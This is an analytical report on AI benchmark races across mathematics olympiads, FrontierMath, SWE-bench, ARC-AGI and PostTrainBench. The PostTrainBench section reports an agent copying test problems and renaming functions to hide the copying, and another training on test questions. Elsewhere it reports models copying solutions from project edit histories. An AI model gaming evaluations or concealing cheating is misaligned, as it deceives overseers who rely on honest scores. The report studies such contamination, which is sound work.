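| IMO 2025 | DeepSeek | 27 Nov 2025 | Gold level | DeepSeek's own evaluation | 131 |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei | 21 July 2026 | 42/42 | IMO | 0 |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 22 July 2026 | 42/42 | IMO | 1 |
| IMO 2026 | NVIDIA | Sept 2026 | 30/42 | IMO | – |

In 2024 Google DeepMind finished one point short of gold, and no rival claimed anything similar. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points, the lowest gold score that year. As Willison noted, they solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. The calendar explains much of why their results appeared together, since nobody could report a score on the 2025 problems before July 2025. The organisers also controlled when companies could publish. According to Cai and Tong's Reuters report, *Google Gemini, OpenAI Gold Medal in Math Olympiad, Advancing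 AI*, they first asked the companies whose results they had certified to wait until 28 July, then let them publish on the 21st. OpenAI had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and said that a board member had allowed it to publish after the closing ceremony on the 19th. The two-day gap therefore reflects publicity arrangements and is not evidence of which company had the ability first.

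The organisers certified only Google's result, but the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that they couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (AFP, 2025).

The date of the gold results matters even less if Epoch AI is right. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the results mostly realised potential that was already there. No model did well at first on the US olympiad in March 2025, but o3-mini seemed to have much of what it needed to solve many of the problems, and Google's Deep Think had solved one of the harder ones by May. On this reading, the ability had been building for months at OpenAI and Google, and the IMO gave them an occasion to finish the work and show it.

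DeepSeek's result did not coincide with any such occasion. Willison described its DeepSeekMath-V2 as the first downloadable model in a field that OpenAI and Google had dominated. The model reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems 131 days after OpenAI, which is almost exactly DeepSeek's delay on AIME. But the Olympiad problems and their solutions had been public since July, so the Olympiad delay is a less demanding comparison, and two intervals from one company are too few to establish a rule.

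#### The perfect scores of 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, both claimed in 2026 to be the first to get full marks. A promotional notice on a Chinese news portal, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), includes Dolinar's congratulations on Huawei's "perfect score of 42 points". A day later, Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) credited Xiaohongshu with being first. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

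Official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, announced perfect scores for four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. He had run the systems himself, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude did the marking.

Those four scores are best treated separately. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sets of AI graders each gave NVIDIA's proofs about 32 points. The extra points were all for Problems 3 and 6, which the human graders had given one point each. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes an independent test with a stricter rule, which gave 7 points for a complete proof and 0 for any proof missing an essential step. Three past medallists reviewed the AI graders' audits. Of five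 models, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in both of the agent harnesses tested. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

The organisers' marking supports perfect scores for two developers, and the AutoFyn test supports a perfect score for a third. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. The same model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, scored 20.7 points in Z.ai's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's.

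### Proofs in code and proofs in prose

Google DeepMind's 2024 system combined two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that worked in formal languages. AlphaProof used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person writing in English can say that the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, so their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). A Lean user has to name *m* + *n* as the number that doubles to the sum, then invoke a rule of algebra that turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*).

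This lets developers search for proofs automatically. A model proposes a step, Lean returns whatever remains to be proved, and the model proposes another. When one approach fails, the search returns to an earlier step and tries a different one. A finished proof is certain to prove the statement, so the developer can train on it without a human marker. AlphaGeometry 2 instead used a language model to guide a symbolic geometry program.

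The drawback was that experts first had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language by hand, and the search took two to three days. In 2025, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, an advanced version of Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in natural language within the contest's time limit. OpenAI had already been working in natural language. Jackson (2025), in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI turned down a version of the contest that did not use natural language because natural-language systems were its priority.

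The change brought Google's method closer to OpenAI's, but the Olympiad alone can't explain it, because it was the target in both years. General-purpose reasoning models had improved in the meantime, so proofs in prose had become cheaper to produce than formal ones. Formal proving remains expensive. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of MathArena, reports that some recent Lean systems cost more than $50 per problem and finds that leading models still can't use Lean reliably on hard research problems.

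The two approaches also had similar methods, despite using different languages. On the day OpenAI announced o1, the Lean user Jason Rute remarked in an online discussion that o1's method was very reminiscent of what already worked for formal proofs: heavy search while answering and self-improvement through reinforcement learning (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*).

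#### Replacing Lean's checker

A developer that stops using Lean can no longer verify proofs with certainty, so it needs another way to tell good proofs from bad. DeepSeek, which had built Lean provers, trained DeepSeekMath-V2 in three roles: writing proofs, looking for faults in them, and checking whether the reported faults are real. It published the design with the model.

NVIDIA's system is based partly on a design that DeepSeek published. Moshkov and colleagues say they largely followed the reinforcement learning rewards in DeepSeek's paper, which also inspired their search procedure. They trained one of their two specialist models on proofs and critiques, many of them written by a newer DeepSeek model. For the other, they kept only problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts, which avoids groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, from which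 a model learns nothing.

Their search began with 384 attempts at each problem, produced by three models using eight sets of instructions. Two of the models then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments found it complete and correct. Otherwise, the models received the best attempts along with the criticisms and wrote 192 revisions, for up to eight rounds. The system then submitted the proof with the highest average score over 48 further judgments. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of chip time, though all six submitted proofs had appeared within the first third of that computation.

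This cycle of writing, checking and revising works with models from different companies. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a pipeline built mainly on Google's Gemini models and tried with models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Human graders scored the pipeline's best version above Google's 2025 gold-medal model on a set of Olympiad-style proof problems.

Developers have still used different methods at the Olympiad. ByteDance stayed with Lean for its Seed-Prover in 2025. In 2026, NVIDIA's system used no tools, while Xiaohongshu's generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*. If 钟's (2026) account in the Chinese trade press, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, is right, Huawei's system turned problems into formal representations and called on programs for algebra and geometry.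 The two systems with official perfect scores in 2026 both used tools, and in that respect they were closer to the formal tradition than Google's and OpenAI's systems had been a year earlier.

### What the contest itself caused

The Olympiad's clearest effect as a target is that companies built systems for it that they would not otherwise have needed in July 2026. Huawei built a special contest agent, and NVIDIA trained two models for proofs. DataNorth notes that Xiaohongshu got its score with a branch of its model inside a custom harness, and released a different version for download on 14 August.

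However, models not built for the contest soon caught up. GPT-5, the best public model that MathArena tested on the 2025 problems, averaged 16 points, 3 short of a bronze medal, even though the testers had it pick its best proof from 32. A year later, Claude Fable 5 could complete the contest in its developer's ordinary coding agent. The average score across MathArena's benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in about the same period, and GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the US olympiad of March 2026. On this evidence, a contest may let a developer show an ability up to a year earlier, but general progress soon brings the same ability to everyone's products.

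Developers would probably have trained on contest problems even without AIME because the answers can be checked automatically, particularly if reinforcement learning on these problems also improves other skills, as some experiments suggest. Automatic checking may also explain why AIME became popular. The 2025 scores on AIME and HMMT fit that explanation better than they fit a race for one particular test.

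### FrontierMath, a target with an owner

Once school contests no longer separated the best models, attention moved to FrontierMath, a private set of very hard problems made by Epoch AI. Each problem has a single answer that a program can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best score was about 5% at the time and 48% in May 2026. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

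The last two figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI issued a corrected version of Tier 4, with 43 problems, in June 2026. The wider revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the correction may account for a good part of the rise from 48%.

At the launch, the leader had only about five points, so no developer could trail by more than that. In Epoch AI's tests of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record in November with 19%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back in January 2026 with 31%, a lead of 12 points, or about six problems. Developers racing for rank would be expected to trade the lead like this, but so would two strong companies that weren't racing and released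 models on different schedules. Successive records also don't show how many days the other developers needed to reach 48% or 97.6%. Measuring that would require each developer's scores on a single version of the test.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and, unlike its rivals, could see most of the original problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement only around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues criticise such benchmarks because selective access gives some developers an unfair advantage and outsiders can't verify the results.

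Tier 4 offers one check on whether the access helped. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, the model should have done better on those. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the result doesn't rule out subtler advantages, since a company that pays for a benchmark can learn what kind of problem to practise before its competitors do.

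## Case histories: agentic coding and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Developers had reason to improve their models' coding both because public tests measured it and because customers paid for it. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve rearranging coloured squares, also have a public ranking, but no company pays for that skill. If models improved as quickly at the puzzles as at coding, then scores can rise quickly without demand from paying customers. The comparison is imperfect because training a model for customers may also make it better at puzzles.

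### How SWE-bench marks a repair

The original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As with the Astropy repair, the scoring program runs the programmers' own tests on the AI model's version of the code. The model never sees these tests, and it gets the point only if they all pass, with no partial credit.

Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks that October. OpenAI then had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these in August 2024. Part of the rise from 1.96% comes from the change of tasks, since the engineers had removed many that were unfair or impossible. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

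### Why scores stalled near 80%

OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark. Its o3 model had failed to solve 138 of the 500 tasks consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The leading models all scored around 80% on this test, according to the technology site devtake, but they may not have been equally good at programming, because two models of quite different ability could get similar scores if faulty tests stopped both of them.

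One of the faulty tasks involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user had asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a model can write a working solution and still fail because it gave the function a different name. OpenAI found tests this narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that wasn't in the description. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though only one is in the description.

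The models still solved some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of the 31 required an option that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorised roughly which software version introduced the option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in Astropy's code word for word.

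OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but not how many each model had memorised, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorisation from the scores. Developers train on public code because it is useful for every kind of programming, and that code includes the answers to SWE-bench. Their scores could therefore have risen together even if none of them had prepared for the test.

### A replacement that lasted less than five months

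OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. The Pro tasks require longer repairs, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files. The leading models' scores were also further apart on the new test. According to devtake, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led with 59.1%, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark with 55.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 51.9%. These gaps support the view that faulty tests had hidden real differences between models on the older benchmark, although devtake is a weak source for the exact numbers.

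Rivals used the same replacement. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, notes that Anthropic cited a score of 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and that the Chinese developer Z.ai claimed first place with GLM-5.1. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise must therefore have begun by November 2025, three months before OpenAI endorsed the test, so OpenAI's recommendation can't have started the race.

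In that July post, OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

The record score of 80.3% represents about 587 passed tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on whose count one uses. Even if the best model had solved every sound task, it must also have passed between 56 and 105 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' edit histories, according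 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the retraction in the same week as a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That timing is a reason for some suspicion, as is the fact that OpenAI competes on these tests. But Artificial Analysis, which has no model to promote, had already reached a similar verdict for a different reason.

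### The next tests

OpenAI has since moved on to other tests. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company cited FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to existing software, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Cognition, an OpenAI customer, wrote FrontierCode and runs OpenAI's models in Devin, the coding agent it sells.

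It is less clear whether the whole field has moved with OpenAI this time. Developers moved together from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's choice of tests since July is evidence about OpenAI alone. If each developer reports a different test that favors its own model, readers will no longer be able to tell from the scores who is ahead.

A developer's own result on a test like Terminal-Bench may also differ from an outsider's, because whoever runs the test chooses the agent program, the hardware and the limits on time and memory. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran that benchmark itself. CAIS fixed faults in the testing software and checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. It also published details of its hardware, since hardware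 can affect coding scores. Terminal-Bench should be at least as sensitive to hardware, because the agent spends the whole test operating a live machine. A gap of a few points between two companies' scores is weak evidence that one model is better unless the same people ran both tests.

Even in a single test run, two models' scores can cover different sets of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the ranking excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

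#### What voters can tell apart

In mid-October 2026, the ten highest-ranked models on Arena's coding list, which is based on votes, came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. Only 22 points separated first place from tenth, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the Elo scale, that gap means the first-place model would win about 53 of 100 contests against the tenth.

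The model in tenth place was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On Arena's list for front-end development, where visitors compare web pages the models built, it was 159 points behind the leader and would win only about 29 contests in 100 against it. ITHome warns against comparing scores between lists, but the gap within each list can be converted to a win rate. Perhaps visitors can judge a web page at a glance but can't easily tell which of two long pieces of code is better. If so, the coding list makes developers look more alike than they are.

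By late November Anthropic held the top three places for front-end work. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists its best model at 1,822 points and Google's best at 1,769. The margins of error, 15 points on each side, don't overlap. This fits Anthropic's reputation for being relatively strong in coding, and the bunched scores on SWE-bench Verified could not have revealed a lead like this.

### Customers as the rival explanation

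The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the large market for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to the arrival of reasoning models. The foundation points out that practice environments for programming are expensive to build, and it expects companies to start by automating the kinds of work where they can assemble the data and earn the money back. xAI's efforts to catch up with Anthropic in coding would also make sense as an attempt to win customers.

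OpenAI had buyers in mind when it launched its new models in November. It released them in Codex on the same day and cut the price of Astra's input and output by 20%, to $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). It also advertised that the smaller model, Sol, scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode at about a fifth of the cost per task. Accuracy rankings don't reflect that saving, but it would matter a great deal to a company with thousands of repairs to make. Early users told OpenAI that the code was tidier, which SWE-bench doesn't measure, and needed fewer corrections.

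Demand alone could therefore explain much of the coding record. It explains less well why several companies quoted the same flawed test in the same months, though companies selling to programmers need some number that programmers recognise. The coding evidence can't separate the influence of demand from that of benchmarks, because developers would do much the same work whether they were pursuing customers or scores.

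### Puzzles that nobody buys

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each starting grid contains several coloured shapes on a black background, and each finished grid contains only the largest shape, now red. The solver should therefore keep only the largest shape in the new grid and paint it red. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. The later version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), keeps this format but uses puzzles chosen so that a program can't easily solve them by trying huge numbers of possible rules. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

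The puzzles were a public target for five years before AI models became good at them. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019. A Kaggle contest the next year offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Most entrants used this approach for another three years, despite two more contests with $100,000 in prizes each. In 2024, entrants in a contest with more than $1 million in prizes raised the best score to 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to each puzzle while solving it. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made their breakthrough on the puzzles around the same time.

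A shared target and prize money were evidently not enough to make scores jump without new methods. But most of the early contestants were not large developers, and the leading companies may have paid little attention to the puzzles before 2024. The years of slow progress are therefore poor evidence about what happens when several rich companies pursue the same score.

Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, and the record stood at 92.5% in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). So by the summer of 2026, the leading scores were close together and near the test's maximum.

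The best score on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have no market, rose by about 82 points in nine months, compared with 57 points in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and both rises began from low scores, which can climb quickly once a method works. Still, developers can improve fast on a public test even when the task has no direct customers.

### Games without instructions

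ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced this as the first major change of format since 2019. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and the game changes only when the player acts. The player isn't told the goal, so it has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and plan its moves.

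The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical person completes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI earns this for the level:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that completed only the first level of every such game, in twice as many moves as a person, would score 1/15 × 0.25, or about 1.7%. A model that learns the basic controls and then gets stuck can therefore end up with a tiny score.

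The organisers keep most of the games secret. Only 25 are public, and 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. These are scores on the private set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
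| March | xAI | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| 1 June | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The squared formula could exaggerate a sudden gain. A model that completed every level could raise its score from about 30% to about 63% just by cutting its moves from 1.8 times the human number to 1.3 times. But most of the gain here probably came from understanding more games, because ARC Prize reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Opus 5, for example, completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

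#### A lead that lasted six weeks

On the day Anthropic took first place in July, its score was almost four times OpenAI's, a lead The Decoder described as wide. About six weeks later, in early September, OpenAI took the lead with a score twice Anthropic's.

Over a longer period, the same scores look more like a synchronised jump. No model had an official ARC-AGI-3 score above 1.5% at the start of June, and by early September two rivals had each passed 30%. When scores are rising this fast, a difference of 30 points can mean a delay of only a few weeks. On a saturated test, by contrast, two developers can be a point apart even though one got there many months earlier. Only two developers made the jump on ARC-AGI-3, however, so it doesn't show that the whole industry improved at once.

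The size of Anthropic's lead in July is also in dispute. Five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI published its complaint about the official harness, which deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up without any company's special features so that comparisons are fair. It was unclear whether the older OpenAI interface used in the tests lacked features that Anthropic's already had.

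OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 30.16%. But it suggests that the true gap between the two models was smaller than the gap between their official scores of 7.8% and 30.16%.

The September results contain another sign that memory matters. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning set to low and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, although more reasoning would be expected to help, or at least do no harm. One plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning writes more of its thoughts into its visible notes, which it can still read on the next move. In the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, the setting made almost no difference, and every score was above 96%.

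### Practice or better reasoning

The gains on ARC-AGI have two main explanations. Developers may have trained their models for the puzzles because the ranking was famous, or their models may have become better at reasoning in general.

Developers cared about the ranking. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, as the organisers allowed, and its staff studied ARC-AGI-3 game by game before publishing their complaint. In September the company listed the benchmark among the main results for GPT-6 Astra. The organisers also offer prize money to attract attention. During this year's contest, ARC Prize (2026) announced a first milestone prize of $37,500 for open-source entries.

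A company can care about a score without training for it, but there is some evidence of training too. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The ARC-AGI puzzles use that colour code, but ARC Prize's instructions to the model had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model must have seen a lot of ARC-AGI data, "either incidentally or intentionally". The exposure could have been incidental because thousands of web pages discuss the puzzles, and a model could pick up the code from ordinary training text.

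A developer could easily practise for the test on purpose, because a program can check the answers. The foundation describes how a model can invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the successful solutions, repeating this until it has seen something close to every puzzle on the private test. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with a version of this method, using artificial puzzles to train a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, up from a best score of 3% at the start of the year. A much larger model with far more practice might score much higher.

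Training of that kind is a less convincing explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results. The organisers had learned from the earlier versions and made the private games unlike the public ones. They also tested how well narrow preparation carries over by hiring researchers to write harnesses for three public games and trying them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. If companies had prepared only for the games they could see, their models should have shown the same uneven results on the private ones, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% in OpenAI's preferred set-up.

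That argument would fail if a company had generated thousands of games of every kind and trained on them. ARC Prize tries to discount such systems in its official ranking, but outsiders can't inspect how a commercial model was trained, so ARC Prize relies on the design of the private games and on what companies choose to disclose.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results in other games are also direct evidence of a more general skill. According to OpenAI, the model could finish *Pokémon FireRed* and complete a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI supplied these examples itself, without failure rates. But the games look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, and a model that had learned only to play on coloured grids would have struggled with them.

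#### Coding may have solved the puzzles

Customers may have unknowingly paid for some of the progress on the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both turned the games into something like algebra. Opus 5 wrote its own equations for reflections, and Astra kept compact notes on each object's position and the exact order of its planned moves. When testers let Astra run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote `maze_solver.py`, then a program for combat, and then one to predict the patrols, according to ARC Prize.

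A programmer would tackle an ARC-AGI-3 game by describing how it works in code, testing the description and correcting mistakes. A model that can do this with unfamiliar systems has most of what the games require, and companies already train their models heavily on code because customers pay for it. If these skills carry over, the puzzles are less independent of coding than they first seem. Two developers that had trained hard for coding customers could both improve at the games in the same summer without either one aiming to.

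This explanation fits the timing and the models' behaviour, but it remains a guess. Nobody has published a version of either model without the coding practice, so nobody knows how it would have played.

#### Tests that would settle it

A simple experiment could reveal ARC-specific training on the older puzzles. Testers could swap the numbers that stand for colours, or replace them with letters, while leaving the rules intact. A model that reasons from the examples should do about as well as before, but one that has learned the format should score lower. Swapped symbols might also confuse a model that had no ARC-specific training, so the testers would need to make the same kind of change to some puzzles that nobody has targeted, for comparison.

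For ARC-AGI-3, the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would be more informative. Researchers could train an older open model on many generated games and then measure its score on the private set. If it came close to the newest models, practice would be enough to explain their scores. If it stayed near zero, the newest models would probably have something that practice on games can't supply. Researchers could also give another copy of the old model the same amount of practice on coding instead, to test whether the skills programmers pay for carry over to the puzzles.

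Developers could answer part of the question by disclosing whether they used ARC-like tasks in reinforcement learning, and how many. Until they do, the best available check is to test every leading model in the same week on a new set of games from a different maker, in a different format. If the gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from general reasoning, the models should rank in a similar order on the new games and do nearly as well as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

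## AI research as a target: public tests and private measures

Tests of AI research are newer than tests of mathematics or coding, and fewer developers report them. The most direct public test is PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent has to train another AI model without human help. It appeared in March 2026, too late for Baack and colleagues to include it in their count of benchmarks.

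The agent receives a small base model, which has been through only the main phase of training, and must raise its score on a given benchmark. It has ten hours, one Nvidia H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. A full evaluation pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 tasks.

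PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks include AIME 2025 and GPQA, so it partly measures how well an agent can prepare a model for tests that developers already compete on.

### One task from start to finish

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Claude first tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it, and Gemma solved none. Claude then searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training script. To keep the test's own problems out of the training data, it also wrote a filter that removed any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval.

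The agent first set the model to go through 203,178 examples twice, but the job hit a time limit after nearly six hours with only 38% done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the material to 20,000 examples and trained again. The new model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma needed the file because Gemma also handles images, and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a last round of training on 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. Claude fees for the whole run came to $4.62.

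The agent made a few research decisions, such as which data to use and how much of it would fit in the time available, but nearly everything else it did was ordinary programming. Training models to code therefore also prepares them for much of this test, even if the developer has never heard of it.

### What the score rewards

Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks in a weighted average. The weight of benchmark *i*, before they scale the weights to add up to 1, is:

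*w*ᵢ = 1 / (score of the official models on *i* − score of the base models on *i*)

The official models are the versions that the base models' own makers trained to follow instructions. On AIME, they score 29.2% and the base models score 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points, so the weight is 1/27.5. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a program's functions correctly, the scores are 85.0% and 1.5%, so the weight is 1/83.5. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL. AIME and GPQA together make up about 45% of the total weight.

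The untrained models average 7.5% on this scale and the official ones 51.1%. Showing the untrained models a few solved examples before each question raises their average to 18.1%, because many of their failures come from answering in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions. A score in the twenties is therefore weak evidence of research ability.

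Agents can also beat the official models on a single benchmark. One of OpenAI's agents trained Gemma to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version. However, the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which the dataset's publishers had labelled "train". Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes the overall average as a measure of broad competence in post-training. The average covers many tasks, but in each one the agent prepares a model for one test and can ignore everything else.

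An AI judge reads the agent's code for signs of cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March results, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Once it copied test problems and changed the function names to hide the copying. In other cases it studied which BFCL questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to fix those errors. This is a cruder version of what Sutskever thought researchers at AI companies do when they take inspiration from evaluations.

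### Tracing a near-tie

In July 2026 the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported PostTrainBench scores of 37.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 34.3% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The same figures appear on Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, where Z.ai says the PostTrainBench team ran the evaluation. Z.ai therefore published a competitor's score alongside its own, but neither company appears to have evaluated its own model.

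The table shows these results beside the March paper's and some newer ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The November column covers only one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, so it isn't comparable with the other two columns.

| Developer | March 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026, one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
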